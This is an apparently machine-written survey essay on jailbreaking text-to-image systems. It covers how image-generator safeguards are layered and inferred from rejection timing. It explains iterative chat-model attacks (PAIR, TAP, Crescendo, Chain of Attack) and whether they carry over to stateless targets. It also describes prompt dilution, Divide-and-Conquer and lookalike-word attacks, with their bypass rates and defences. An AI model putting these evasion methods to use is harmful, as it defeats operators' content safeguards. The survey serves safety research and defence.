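# Iterative jailbreak methods from chat models applied to text-to-image systems without memory

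## How image generators are guarded, and what it means that they keep no memory

A text-to-image model is a machine learning model that turns a written prompt into a picture. OpenAI's DALL·E made these models widely known in 2021, and by 2022 the best were producing pictures close in quality to real photographs. The models can also produce pictures their operators do not want to supply, such as gore or convincing fakes of real people, so operators add safeguards. A jailbreak is an input that gets a system to produce content the safeguards are meant to prevent.

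Some jailbreaks of chat models rely on repeated requests. The attacker revises a request after studying the reply, or gradually leads the conversation towards the forbidden subject. An image generator may give the attacker less to work with. Many treat every request as their first, so an innocuous opening turn doesn't help with the next one. Such a generator is a stateless target, meaning that its response depends only on the current request and on chance. How well an iterative attack works on a stateless target depends partly on whether the attack needs the target to store the conversation or only needs the attacker to keep a record of it. It also depends on how the generator makes images and where its safeguards are placed.

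### From prompt to picture

Image generators usually use latent diffusion. *What the DAAM* (2022), a study of how the words of a prompt affect the parts of a picture, describes the components. A text encoder turns the prompt into a list of vectors, one for each token (a word or a piece of one). A denoising network works on the latent, a compressed numerical version of the picture. The latent starts as random noise, and the network removes some of the noise at each step, guided by the encoded prompt. A decoder then expands the finished latent into pixels.

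The seed is the number that fixes the random noise. With all other settings unchanged, the same prompt and seed give the same picture. With a different seed, a prompt for a cat gives a different cat in a different pose.

The guidance comes through a mechanism called cross-attention. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) gives it as

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

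Here Q holds a "query" vector for each location in the half-finished picture, K and V hold a "key" and a "value" vector for each token of the prompt, and d is the length of the query and key vectors. The network compares each location's query with every token's key. The softmax function turns those comparisons into positive weights that sum to one, and the location receives the weighted average of the value vectors. A patch where an otter is taking shape can therefore draw mostly on the word "otter". In Stable Diffusion, a widely used open model, the text encoder is CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with captions. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) puts the encoder at about 123 million parameters and the denoising network at about 860 million.

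An image model uses the whole prompt at every step, which matters for jailbreaks. The weights sum to one, so every added word competes with the rest for influence on the picture. *When Memory Becomes a Vulnerability* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with chat models. An attacker who wraps a question in a long story can expect a chat model to treat the story as background and answer the question, whereas an image model draws the story. Too much scene-setting leads to semantic drift, the loss of the intended content as an attacker rewrites or pads a prompt.

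### One request through the safeguards

OpenAI's *Image generation* tool documentation includes a harmless example request for a gray tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf. Suppose an operator has banned pictures of scarves. *Exposing the Guardrails* (Villa, Mirza and Pöpper, 2025) maps existing ways of enforcing such a ban onto a general pipeline that covers both diffusion models and autoregressive models, which build a picture piece by piece.

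The simplest safeguard is a keyword list, which rejects any prompt that contains a listed word, such as "scarf". It is quick and takes little compute, but it misses everything that is not on the list. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (2025), a safety benchmark, tested a keyword filter in front of Stable Diffusion 1.4, by now a very old model. Its "risk ratio" reflects how well prompts defeat the safeguards. Risky prompts in their plain form had an average ratio of 0.02, and five methods of rewording them raised the average to between 0.10 and 0.64, depending on the method. In the illegal trade category, even the plain prompts reached 0.18, presumably because people can ask for such things without using any listed word.

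A text classifier is a model that estimates from the whole prompt whether the request breaks the rules, so it may catch a scarf that the user has described without naming. A related check compares the prompt's embedding, the numerical form produced by the text encoder, with the embeddings of known forbidden content and rejects the prompt if they are too close. Keyword lists, classifiers and embedding checks are all input filters, which act on the prompt before the system generates anything.

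Some systems also place a language model between the user and the image model, mainly to improve the pictures. In OpenAI's example, the language model rewrites the prompt to clarify that the otter, not the cat, wears the scarf, and adds that both animals are cute and friendly. If scarves were banned, the language model could refuse the request. It could also remove the scarf from the prompt, so that the user would still get a good picture, but not the one requested.

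The output filter comes last and checks the picture after it is generated. An image classifier that looks for scarves is unaffected by how the user phrased the request, and it will also catch a scarf that nobody asked for. Some output filters check the prompt and the picture together. The drawback is that the operator has already spent the compute to generate the picture.

### What DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3 appear to have done

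Operators seldom publish the layout of their safeguards, so Villa and colleagues inferred OpenAI's, largely by timing rejections. A word list can reject a prompt almost at once, while an image classifier can reject only after the system has spent several seconds generating an image, so the delay suggests which stage produced the rejection.

For DALL·E 2, the researchers took 25 words that the system always rejected and paired each with a slightly altered version. The system rejected the original words within a quarter of a second. It also rejected the altered ones, but later and at more variable times. This suggests that the system checks prompts against a word list and then runs a second check on the text, which the researchers thought might compare embeddings.

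DALL·E 3's fastest rejection took just over a second, compared with 0.14 seconds for DALL·E 2. The longer delay fits a language model that revises the prompt before any other filter acts. Most rejections arrived within five seconds, but a small group came at around 12.5 seconds, slightly after the most common time for a successful picture, which suggests an output filter. The group is small, so it might be doubtful evidence on its own, but a separate set of 40 errors from ChatGPT, OpenAI's chat product, supports the same conclusion. One type of error message in that set appeared only after the time when prompt revision normally ended.

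The researchers sent 84 adversarial prompts to both systems. DALL·E 3 rejected 11 that DALL·E 2 accepted, but it also accepted 8 that DALL·E 2 rejected, so it did not simply add to the older filters. The study also found weaknesses specific to the new arrangement. Protection varied across the 27 languages tested, and the language model and the CLIP encoder could interpret the same sentence differently, so some text that satisfied the language model's rules still produced the forbidden subject.

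All of this is inference, and OpenAI has not confirmed the layout, but it has outlined the safeguards for its more recent models. According to its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, a language model first checks each request against policy and can refuse it. A "safety reasoning model", which handles both text and images, then monitors everything that goes into the image generator and inspects the finished picture before the user gets it. This order resembles the one Villa and colleagues inferred for DALL·E 3.

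Attackers also now have less need to time responses to infer where a request was blocked. OpenAI's *Image generation* guide for developers says that when the safeguards block a request, the error message may state whether this happened at the input or the output stage, along with a broad category such as violence. It does not give the classifier's scores. These details help honest developers understand what went wrong, but they also give an iterative attack the feedback it needs. Villa and colleagues were concerned that response times could provide such feedback, and proposed delaying each rejection by a random time typical of successful requests.

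OpenAI's *Deprecations* page records that the company announced the removal of both DALL·E models from its API on 14 November 2025 and removed them on 12 May 2026. It has since retired the DALL·E tool inside ChatGPT as well. A large share of the published work on jailbreaking commercial image generators tested one of these two models, and nobody can now repeat those tests. OpenAI has also shut down every GPT Image model before gpt-image-2, and it will withdraw gpt-image-2, an April 2026 model, on 10 February 2027. Researchers can still rerun experiments on open models such as Stable Diffusion, but those experiments test whatever filters the researchers attach, not the ones a company uses.

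### What counts as getting through

Figures from different studies are also hard to compare because "success" has at least two meanings. The bypass rate is the share of prompts that the filters let through, whatever the resulting picture shows. The attack success rate is the share of goals for which the system returned a picture that a judge, either a model or a person, finds unsafe and a match for the goal. Suppose researchers write 100 adversarial prompts, one for each of 100 forbidden goals. If the filters let 60 through and the judge finds that 15 of the resulting pictures qualify, the bypass rate is 60% and the attack success rate is 15%. A reader who mistakes the bypass rate for the attack success rate will think the attack succeeds four times as often as it does.

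Careful studies report the two separately. *Mind the Gap* (2026), for example, counts a bypass when a prompt passes the input filter and an image results, and lists attack success rate as a separate measure. It also scores semantic consistency, using CLIP to estimate how closely the picture matches the original unsafe request. OpenAI's system card similarly divides outcomes into safe pictures, blocked requests and unsafe pictures that reached the user. In the invented experiment, these would be 45, 40 and 15, respectively.

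The denominator of an attack success rate can also mislead. Suppose the 100 prompts were instead five attempts at each of 20 goals. The same 15 unsafe pictures could all belong to three goals, for an attack success rate of 15%, or be spread over 15 goals, for a rate of 75%. An attack success rate therefore means little without the query budget, which is the number of requests the attacker may send to the target for one goal.

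Of the 85 prompts that failed, 40 were refused outright and 45 produced a harmless picture instead of the one the attacker wanted. Zhao and colleagues call the first outcome under-detoxification, where the prompt is still recognisably unsafe and the filters stop it. They call the second over-detoxification, where the attacker has cleaned up the prompt so thoroughly that the unsafe content has gone. An attacker revising a prompt would move further from the original request after a refusal and back towards it after a harmless picture.

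A picture may be harmless because of the attacker's wording or because a language model revised the prompt before the picture was made. Villa and colleagues took 33 English adversarial prompts that DALL·E 3 had accepted and used OpenAI's text moderation tool to score each one before and after the language model's revision. The median score for harmful content fell by about 84%. Because the tool scored only the text, this does not show that the pictures were safe. It does suggest that much of DALL·E 3's protection came from quietly revising prompts, which a count of refusals would miss.

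### The same model, with and without a memory

A stateless target can now have a more exact definition. Let x be the current request and let M stand for the whole guarded system, filters included. Then

y = M(x, seed)

where y is either a picture or a refusal, and "seed" covers every source of chance. A target with memory has one more input:

y = M(history, x, seed)

The history is target-side memory, meaning earlier turns that the attacked system itself keeps and uses. Zhao and colleagues describe the second case in more detail. Input filters check the user's messages, a memory component combines them, the image model generates an image from the combined text, and an output filter checks the result. Methods of combining the messages range from pasting the whole conversation together to summarising it. In such a design, the image model itself may still keep no memory. It receives one prompt,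 which another component has assembled from many turns.

Statelessness is therefore a property of the interface rather than of the image model behind it. OpenAI's current documentation, for example, describes two ways to use the same image models. The Image API suits developers who want to generate or edit one picture from one prompt. The Responses API lets a chat model use the image model within a conversation. If the developer passes along the identifier of the previous response, the chat model can choose whether to draw a new picture or edit an earlier one. The guide's example of a follow-up request, to make the cat and the otter look realistic, makes sense only because the system has access to the first turn. Ordinary ChatGPT users can also ask for changes to an image within the conversation, according to OpenAI's *Images in ChatGPT* help page.

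Zhao and colleagues wrote in 2025 that memory of this kind exists only in online chat services and not in APIs. That no longer holds for OpenAI, so the statement "we tested the API" does not establish whether the target had a memory. A system without memory can also receive earlier results, as when a developer uploads an earlier picture to the Image API and asks for an edit. The system is still stateless under the definition, since the caller supplies the picture as part of x.

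To measure the effect of memory, an experiment could run the same attack on the conversational route with and without the conversation history. This would be a cleaner test than comparing the two routes, which may differ in rewriting as well as memory because a chat model also revises the prompt on the conversational route.

Random variation can also make a system seem to have memory. Villa and colleagues noticed that DALL·E 3 sometimes rejected a prompt and then accepted the identical prompt on another request, or the reverse. They attributed this to randomness in the language model that revised the prompts. The system need not have changed between requests, and an attacker can exploit the variation without learning anything. If a prompt has a 5% chance of producing the unsafe picture on each request, and requests are independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 identical requests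 is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

Even when an image generator keeps no memory, the operator of a real service can log requests and suspend an account that shows a pattern of misuse. Unless that happens, an attacker's failed attempts have no effect on the target's later answers. The attacking program can still store every prompt it has sent and every picture or refusal it has received, and use that record to write its next request. This record is attacker-side memory, and an attacker can keep it against any target that responds.

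## Four iterative attacks on chat models, and where each keeps its memory

Between October 2023 and May 2024, researchers published four iterative attacks on chat models: PAIR, TAP, Crescendo and Chain of Attack. In each, an attacker model writes a prompt, reads the reply and uses it to write the next one. PAIR and TAP send every prompt as a new request. Crescendo and Chain of Attack hold a conversation, so they need a target that can use the earlier turns.

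### PAIR: many short runs of trial and error

*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), which only needs to send prompts to the target and read its replies. An attacker model receives a goal and writes a prompt, which the program sends to the target. A judge decides whether the reply meets the goal. If it does, the attack ends. If not, the program adds the prompt, the reply and the verdict to the attacker model's conversation, and the attacker model assesses what went wrong before writing the next prompt.

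Only the attacker model has access to this growing conversation. Chao and colleagues write that the target "responds without context or history", and in their algorithm each reply depends only on the current prompt. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) uses PAIR as a single-turn baseline for multi-turn attacks and also hides the attack history from the target.

PAIR's record of earlier attempts is also short. It makes 30 separate runs at each goal, with at most three prompts per run, so the query budget is 90 and no prompt can draw on more than two earlier failures. Chao and colleagues chose short runs after trying longer ones. Successes were most likely on the first or second prompt, later prompts added less and less, and in runs of more than 50 prompts the attacker model got stuck in a loop. A success on the first prompt does not depend on memory, so PAIR works partly because it starts afresh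 many times.

In the July 2024 revision of the paper, PAIR succeeded on 88 of 100 goals against Vicuna, an open model with little safety training. Its success rate was 73% on Gemini Pro, 51% on GPT-3.5 and 48% on GPT-4, but only 4% on Llama 2, and 3% and 0% on two early Claude models. Successful attacks on GPT-4 took about 24 queries on average. Llama Guard, a model trained to classify unsafe text, judged whether attacks succeeded. GPT-4's judgments matched those of human annotators more often (88% of the time against 76%) but included more false positives, and Chao and colleagues chose Llama Guard because they preferred to undercount successes.

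### TAP: the same loop with selection

*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) introduced TAP, or Tree of Attacks with Pruning, two months later. TAP builds directly on PAIR, which is the special case with one branch and no pruning.

Suppose TAP's attacker model writes four versions of a request, and an evaluator model drops one before it reaches the target because its meaning has changed. The other three go to the target, and the evaluator scores the replies 2, 5 and 7 out of 10. Only a 10 counts as success, so the attacker model writes four new versions of each of the three requests. When more than ten candidates remain after scoring, TAP keeps the ten best. The attack stops at the first score of 10 or when the tree reaches its maximum depth, which Mehrotra and colleagues set at ten. That allows up to 400 queries, though the average was below 30 for most targets.

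In TAP's algorithm, each branch has its own history of prompts, replies and scores, which the attacker model uses to write the next version of the prompt. The target model isn't given this history, so its reply depends only on the prompt just sent, as in PAIR's algorithm.

On 50 harmful requests, TAP succeeded against GPT-4 90% of the time with an average of 28.8 queries, while PAIR succeeded 60% of the time with 39.6. Against Claude 3 Opus, TAP reached 60% and PAIR 24%, but TAP needed about twice as many queries. Neither succeeded often against Llama 2. Mehrotra and colleagues also tested the attacks with Llama Guard replacing the target's unsafe replies with a refusal, much as an output filter would. With Llama Guard in place, TAP's success rate on GPT-4 fell to 84% and PAIR's to 39%.

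The researchers then removed parts of TAP to see which ones mattered. Against GPT-4 Turbo, the full method succeeded 84% of the time. Without branching, the success rate dropped to 48%, even though the researchers repeated the attack 40 times per goal to make up for the smaller search. Without the check for off-topic prompts, it was 72%, and the attack used more than twice as many queries. One reason is that an off-topic prompt kept in the attacker's memory made the next prompt more likely to be off-topic too. An attack on an image generator would probably need this check even more, because such attacks often fail through semantic drift.

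### Crescendo: letting the target talk itself into it

Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024) presented Crescendo in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*. The attack starts with a harmless question related to the goal. Each later prompt builds on what the target has just written and asks for slightly more. No single prompt needs to look harmful, because much of the harmful material is in the target's own replies.

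The automated version keeps two histories. The target's history contains the prompts it has answered and its full replies. The attacker's history contains every prompt, including refused ones, with a summary of each reply and the judge's estimate of how much of the task is done. When the target refuses, the program deletes the refused prompt from the target's history but not from the attacker's, so the attacker model can use the refusal to write its next prompt while the target has no record of it. The program continues until the judge declares the task accomplished, within a limit of ten rounds of conversation and ten such deletions.

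Russinovich and colleagues ran the attack ten times on each of 50 tasks. Against GPT-4, it succeeded in 56.2% of runs on average, and at least once on 49 of the 50 tasks. Against Gemini Pro, it succeeded in 82.6% of runs on average, and at least once on every task. In the same test, PAIR averaged 40% on GPT-4 and 33% on Gemini Pro.

Russinovich and colleagues also tested the effect of removing earlier turns, using a three-turn conversation with Llama 2 70B. The goal was a mild one, to get a paragraph containing a particular swear word. The first turn asked about swearing in general, the second asked about that word, and the third asked for the paragraph without naming the word. They estimated compliance from how likely the reply was to begin with "Sure" rather than "I", which usually opens a refusal.

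Compliance on the third turn was 99.9% with all three turns in place and 17.3% without the first. When the researchers kept both earlier turns but named the word in the third, compliance fell below 1%.

This is one example with a rough measure, but it shows the problem a stateless target would pose. If the third turn is sent alone, the target can't identify the word it refers to. Rewriting the turn to name the word solves that, but the explicit version hardly ever worked, even with the rest of the conversation in context.

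### Chain of Attack: comparing replies with and without the history

*Chain of Attack* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) plans the conversation in advance. A language model drafts several chains of prompts, each leading from a safe topic towards the goal, and the attack starts from the most suitable one. The program then revises the chain as the replies come in.

Its feedback is a similarity score, which measures how close a reply is in meaning to the goal. At turn t the program compares three scores:

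- S(t), for the reply to the current prompt when the target has the conversation so far
- S′(t), for the reply to the same prompt without the conversation
- S(t−1), for the reply at the previous turn

The attack moves to the next turn only if S(t) is higher than both other scores, meaning that the reply is closer to the goal than the last one and that the conversation helped. Scores of 0.62, 0.41 and 0.50, in the order of the list, would meet both conditions. Scores of 0.45, 0.58 and 0.50 would mean that the history is making the attack less effective, so the program returns to the previous turn. In all other cases it stays at the current turn, and the attacker model rewrites the current prompt.

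A separate judge model, GPT-3.5, checks whether each reply is unsafe and meets the goal. The attack ends when a reply meets both criteria or after 20 iterations, and a conversation can have at most five turns. On 50 goals, Chain of Attack succeeded 68% of the time against GPT-3.5, compared with 60% for PAIR. Against Llama 2, Chain of Attack succeeded 28% of the time and PAIR 10%, while PAIR did slightly better against Vicuna. Sending the planned chain without revising it succeeded 28% of the time against GPT-3.5, so most of the attack's success depended on feedback.

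### The same attacks under the same rules

These results are hard to compare. PAIR's success rate against GPT-4 was 48% in its own paper and 60% in TAP's. Crescendo's paper reported 40% per run, or 76% when one success in ten runs was enough. Yang and colleagues found Chain of Attack generally stronger than PAIR, but Russinovich and colleagues found Chain of Attack much weaker, at 22% on GPT-4. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in safety evaluation, does not compare published multi-turn success rates, because the studies differ in their goals, turn limits, target versions, judges and stopping rules.

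In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran five multi-turn attacks on 159 goals. Each attempt allowed ten interactions with the target and no restarts, and counted as a success only when three judges agreed. Crescendo succeeded on 67.3% of goals against GPT-4o but only 18.3% against GPT-5. Chain of Attack's success rate fell from 44.7% to 11.3% between the same two models.

The choice of judge alone made a large difference. With up to 50 interactions, Chain of Attack appeared to succeed on 81.1% of goals against GPT-5 under its own judge, but on 20.8% when all three judges had to agree on the same attacks. Crescendo's rate differed much less, at 24.1% under its own judge and 19.0% when all three had to agree.

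Newer chat models therefore resist these attacks better, but repeated attempts still raise the success rate. *CoFiBreak* (2026) reports that Crescendo succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 on 10.7% of goals in one attempt and 40.9% within ten. If every goal had been equally hard and the attempts independent, ten attempts would have succeeded on about 68% of goals, so some goals were probably much harder than others. *CoFiBreak*'s own multi-turn attack, trained only against a small Llama model, reached 52.8% on Opus 4.6 within ten attempts and 89.9% on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

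### What is left when the target forgets

All four attacks can be written in the same form. Let x(t) be the prompt sent at attempt t, y(t) the response, and a(t) the attacker's record afterwards. The record changes by some rule U:

a(t) = U(a(t−1), x(t), y(t))

The attacker model then uses a(t) and the goal to write x(t+1). TAP keeps one such record for each of several branches and discards the less promising branches.

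In all four attacks, the attacker holds all three terms in U, so the update still works against a stateless target. The way the target produces y(t) may change. PAIR and TAP already treat the target as stateless, with y(t) = M(x(t), seed). Crescendo and Chain of Attack rely on y(t) = M(history, x(t), seed) and lose the history when the target does not store it.

Suppose a user asks for an otter on a cold day, then for something warm around its neck, and then for a longer one. A system with access to the conversation draws an otter in a long scarf, but a stateless generator receives only the request for "a longer one" and draws something unrelated. A Crescendo attacker would have the same problem, because it would have a complete record of the conversation but be sending follow-ups to a target that had no record of it.

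Chain of Attack's rule for moving forward fails without a history, because S(t) and S′(t) then measure the same thing and are equal apart from random variation. The attack advances only when S(t) is higher than S′(t), so it never advances. It can't go back either, because that requires S(t) to be below S(t−1) and S′(t) to be above it. It can only rewrite the current prompt, which makes it a less direct version of PAIR.

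*Reject, Remember, Retry* (Novikova, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer using a chat model through an API typically sends the earlier messages with each request. This is why Crescendo's program can delete a refusal from the target's history. These attacks therefore need a target that accepts earlier turns and treats them as a conversation, but the target doesn't have to store them. An image generator that takes a single prompt has no separate place for earlier turns, although an attacker could try to write the whole exchange into that prompt, as a single-prompt form of Crescendo does.

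### The prediction, and how far to trust it

PAIR and TAP should carry over to a stateless image generator once the judge can assess pictures, while Crescendo and Chain of Attack should lose the mechanism that sets them apart. Russinovich and colleagues similarly wrote that systems without a history may be more resilient to Crescendo. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (2025), an overview of methods for attacking language models in safety tests, makes the same point. Both claims are based on how the attack works, not on tests of a stateless target.

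Russinovich and colleagues got ChatGPT and Gemini to produce pictures that the systems would have refused if asked directly. They first used Crescendo to obtain the forbidden text and then asked for a picture to go with it, so the systems had the whole conversation as context for the image request. This result fits the prediction but doesn't test it.

PAIR's tactics may not carry over to image generators, even if its loop does. Role-playing prompts alone could account for 82 of the 88 goals on which PAIR succeeded against Vicuna. An image generator tends to draw any scene-setting in the prompt, so the attacker model would have to find other approaches. It might also have less to learn from, because a chat model's refusal often contains some explanation, while an image service may return only an error message.

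Even if the prediction is right, Crescendo and Chain of Attack could still succeed sometimes, because with enough attempts, some prompts will get through without help from a conversation. In the swearing example, Llama 2 complied with the second turn 36.2% of the time even when it was sent alone. Yang and colleagues noticed that Chain of Attack tended to become a single-turn attack on their more extreme goals.

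The same is true of PAIR and TAP, which makes it harder to say how much they gain from memory. The best evidence comes from a multi-turn attack that Novikova and colleagues tested on GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, both old models by then. Their program removes failed turns from the target's history. Within five runs, the attack succeeded on 36.1% of goals when the attacker model lost those turns too, and on 48.3% when it was also told why each removed turn had failed. The target's history followed the same rules in both versions, so the difference of about 12 percentage points is a fair estimate of what the attacker's memory added. The equivalent test for an attack on an image generator would be to run it with and without its record, on the same query budget.

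## Prompt dilution and rewriting: attacks that need no feedback

Some attacks on image generators use a prompt written from the goal alone. The attacker sends it and accepts the result without iterating. In the notation used for PAIR and the other chat attacks, these attacks have no record a(t) and no update rule U. They work equally well whether or not the target has a memory, so they provide a baseline. An iterative attack on a stateless target is worth its extra queries only if it does better than this baseline.

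### How extra detail got past Stable Diffusion's filter

The company Stability AI released Stable Diffusion in August 2022 with an output filter but no explanation of how the filter worked. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, worked it out from the public code. The filter passes each finished picture through CLIP's image encoder, which turns it into a vector of 768 numbers. It then compares that vector with 17 fixed ones, each of which is CLIP's encoding of a sensitive word or phrase. The measure is cosine similarity:

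cos(u, v) = u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity is higher the more closely two vectors point in the same direction. Each concept has its own threshold, between 0.18 and 0.22, and the filter blocks a picture if its similarity to any concept exceeds that concept's threshold. The filter becomes slightly stricter when a picture is close to one of three additional "special care" concepts, all depictions of children.

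The code contained the filter's 17 concepts only in encoded form. Rando and colleagues ran a long list of words through the same encoder, looked for exact matches and recovered 15 of them. All 17 concerned nudity or sex. The filter did not check for violence or gore, so generating those images required no jailbreak.

Even sexual content got through when the prompt included enough unrelated detail, a strategy the researchers called prompt dilution. One diluted prompt evaded the filter about half the time, but the researchers gave it as an example and did not measure the evasion rate over a set of prompts.

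Some invented numbers show why it works. Suppose an operator bans scarves and sets the threshold at 0.20. A picture of nothing but a scarf would score 0.28 against the concept "scarf", and a picture without one would score 0.12. If w is the scarf's share of the picture's encoding, a rough model of the score is

s = 0.28w + 0.12(1 − w)

A close-up of the scarf (w = 0.9) scores 0.264, and the filter blocks it. An otter wearing the same scarf in a crowded market (w = 0.3) scores 0.168 and passes, although the scarf is clearly visible. Real CLIP encodings don't average this neatly, but the filter has the same weakness because it gives each concept a single score for the whole picture.

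Lowering the threshold would catch the market scene but cause more false alarms, which the real filter already produced. It blocked 8 of 15 pictures of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, and none when the researchers replaced Trump with Joe Biden in the prompt. Rando and colleagues suggested dividing the picture into its components and checking each one. In the invented example, the scarf would then score 0.28 in both pictures. They also suggested retraining CLIP to give explicit content more weight.

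The padding in this attack helps only because the model draws the objects it describes, and those extra objects move the image's encoding away from the forbidden concept. Against an input filter, padding can help before the system draws anything.

### Describing a scene part by part

*Harnessing LLM to Attack LLM-Guarded Text-to-Image Models* (Deng and Chen, 2023) describes the Divide-and-Conquer Attack, which targets input filters. A language model separates the forbidden scene into components, such as the people, their clothes, their actions and the background. It rewords any component that would look suspicious by itself, describing only its appearance, and then joins the pieces into a fluent paragraph. To get a picture with a banned scarf, the paragraph might describe an otter, a riverbank and a long strip of orange wool, without mentioning a scarf. Fluency matters because a language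 model acting as a filter can reject the nonsense that automated searches for substitute tokens often produce.

Deng and Chen targeted DALL·E 3 and Midjourney V6, another commercial image generator. They collected 100 prompts, about 20 each for violence, gore, crime, discrimination and sexual content, and confirmed that both services rejected all of them. They then used six language models to rewrite the prompts into 3,600 adversarial versions, an average of 36 per original. Rewriting a prompt with GPT-4 cost about 3.5 cents.

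The rewriting doesn't use the target's responses. Most of the tests used DALL·E 3's API, which receives the whole prompt at once, so the attack doesn't need the target to remember anything. Deng and Chen also gave one adversarial prompt to DALL·E 3's chat interface a sentence at a time. The picture came closer to the original request with each sentence, though this was a single demonstration.

### What "above 85%" counts

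The attack is best known for a success rate above 85% on DALL·E 3, a figure from the abstract of a 2024 version of the paper. That version's results section gives an average of 80.4% for prompts sent once. A later version reports between 46.8% and 76.6%, depending on which language model rewrote the prompts. All of these are bypass rates per adversarial prompt, so they don't show how many of the 100 original requests an attacker could eventually fulfil.

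The paper also reports bypass rates of up to 98% for "re-use" attacks, in which the researchers sent each prompt ten more times. They chose prompts whose first images had matched the original requests well, so a high rate is not surprising. This selection also introduced a form of feedback that the rewriting itself didn't use.

In the 2024 version, volunteers judged about half of the re-use pictures harmful, and their ratings of how well the pictures matched the original requests mostly fell between 2.5 and 3 out of 5. The attack success rate for a fresh prompt was probably lower than the 40% obtained by multiplying 80.4% by a half, because the volunteers saw pictures from hand-picked prompts. Gore did particularly badly, apparently because a gory scene contains little else for the language model to describe. In a later test on gpt-image-2, *Mind the Gap* found that 93% of Divide-and-Conquer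 prompts passed but only 0% to 2% gave an unsafe picture on the first try.

### Summarising the prompt before classifying it

If the attack hides a request in padding, the operator can try to remove the padding. Cooper, Narnoli and Surdeanu (2024), in *Finding a Wolf in Sheep's Clothing*, tested a filter that summarizes the prompt and then classifies the summary.

The researchers started with Deng and Chen's 100 inappropriate prompts and 900 appropriate ones from a public collection. GPT-3.5 Turbo applied the Divide-and-Conquer rewriting to all the inappropriate prompts and to half of the appropriate ones, so a classifier couldn't succeed just by recognising the style. After they removed failed rewrites and two examples, 940 prompts remained. They used half for training, a quarter for validation and a quarter for testing.

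The experiment compared two summarisers (a small language model and GPT-4o) and two classifiers (a small model trained on the data and GPT-4o given two examples). Precision (P) is the share of flagged prompts that were inappropriate, recall (R) is the share of inappropriate prompts that the classifier flagged, and F1 combines them as 2PR / (P + R).

| Classifier | Text classified | Precision | Recall | F1 |
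|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | Full prompts | 96% | 92% | 94% |
| Small model | Small model's summaries | 96% | 100% | 98% |
| Small model | GPT-4o's summaries | 89% | 100% | 94% |
| GPT-4o | Full prompts | 33% | 96% | 49% |
| GPT-4o | Small model's summaries | 82% | 75% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o's summaries | 83% | 79% | 81% |

Summarising the prompts raised GPT-4o's score from 49% to 81% by reducing false alarms, but it also made the model miss more attacks. The published rates imply that 24 of the 235 test prompts were inappropriate. Given the full prompts, GPT-4o caught 23 of the 24 and wrongly flagged about 47 harmless prompts. Given its own summaries, it caught 19 and wrongly flagged about 4. Whether an operator should accept four more missed attacks for so many fewer false alarms depends on what the attacks would produce.

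The small classifier's improvement was more useful because it caught all 24 prompts without raising more false alarms, though it had already caught 22 when given the full prompts. A classifier trained on padded prompts may need little help from a summariser.

Cooper and colleagues acknowledge they tested only one kind of attack. They also generated no pictures, so some of the prompts their filter caught might have been harmless in practice. They did not test an attacker who knew about the summariser and wrote prompts to get past it.

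### Replacing a word with something that looks the same

Summarising should be less effective against an attack that adds no padding. Huang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Perception-Guided Jailbreak Against Text-to-Image Models*, used a language model to find the unsafe words in a prompt and replace each with a phrase for something that looks similar but means something else. If an operator banned snow, for example, the attacker could ask for icing sugar, and a summary of that prompt would still mention only icing sugar.

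The paper states the condition for replacing an unsafe word δ with a phrase θ as

Sim(P(δ), P(θ)) ≈ 1 and Sim(S(δ), S(θ)) ≪ 1

where P stands for how something looks to people and S for what the text means. This is a description of the aim and not something that the program calculates. The language model receives an explanation and a few examples, and its sense of what looks alike does the rest. Rewriting a prompt took 5.5 seconds on average, against 65 seconds for Divide-and-Conquer, and neither method queried the target.

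Huang and colleagues tested six image generators, including DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3, with 1,000 prompts written by GPT-4, 200 in each of five categories. Their "attack success rate" is another bypass rate. On DALL·E 3 it ranged from 60.5% for pornographic prompts to 98% for illegal activity. On the open model SDXL, every method they compared scored 100%, which reflects the lack of an effective filter more than the strength of the attacks.

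It is hard to know how much of this the rewriting achieved, because the results don't include bypass rates for the original prompts. But the substitutions clearly helped in a separate test, where Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to identify harmful prompts. It missed 12.2% of the originals and 43.8% of the rewritten ones.

A lookalike also makes it unclear what counts as an unsafe picture. If the model draws icing sugar that is recognisable as icing sugar, the attacker gets a picture of a dessert. The attack works only if the substance looks ambiguous or the rest of the scene makes people see it as snow. A bypass rate cannot distinguish these outcomes.

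Later tests based on the pictures themselves found much less success. *RISE* (Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the attack's reported results on an open model to within a few points, but human reviewers confirmed no successes on DALL·E 3. The comparison used nudity, the hardest category for Huang and colleagues, and counted only explicit pictures. OpenAI may also have strengthened the filters between the two studies. The result is therefore weak evidence about the other four categories and is compatible with a bypass rate of 60%.

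On gpt-image-2, *Mind the Gap* found that 78% of the Perception-Guided prompts passed. The first picture was unsafe for 2% or 4% of them, depending on which of two automatic detectors was used. With four pictures per prompt, at least one was unsafe for 20% or 22%, even though the attacker learned nothing between draws. The sample was small, apparently 45 prompts, and the detectors could miss unsafe pictures or flag safe ones. Kharlapenko and colleagues compared a version of one of the detectors with human labels for nudity on the same image model and found that it missed about four in five of the explicit pictures.

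### Rewording by hand

These two attacks require little expertise, but they use a language model to do the rewriting. In *Low-Effort Jailbreak Attacks Against Text-to-Image Safety Filters*, Mustafa, Ye and colleagues (2026) examined what people could do with ordinary language and no tools. They sorted rewordings into five types, such as presenting the subject as art or as educational material, and made 150 attempts with each type. Success rates on Gemini, Sora, Grok and Qwen ranged from 49% to 74%, and the same type of rewording did best on all four.

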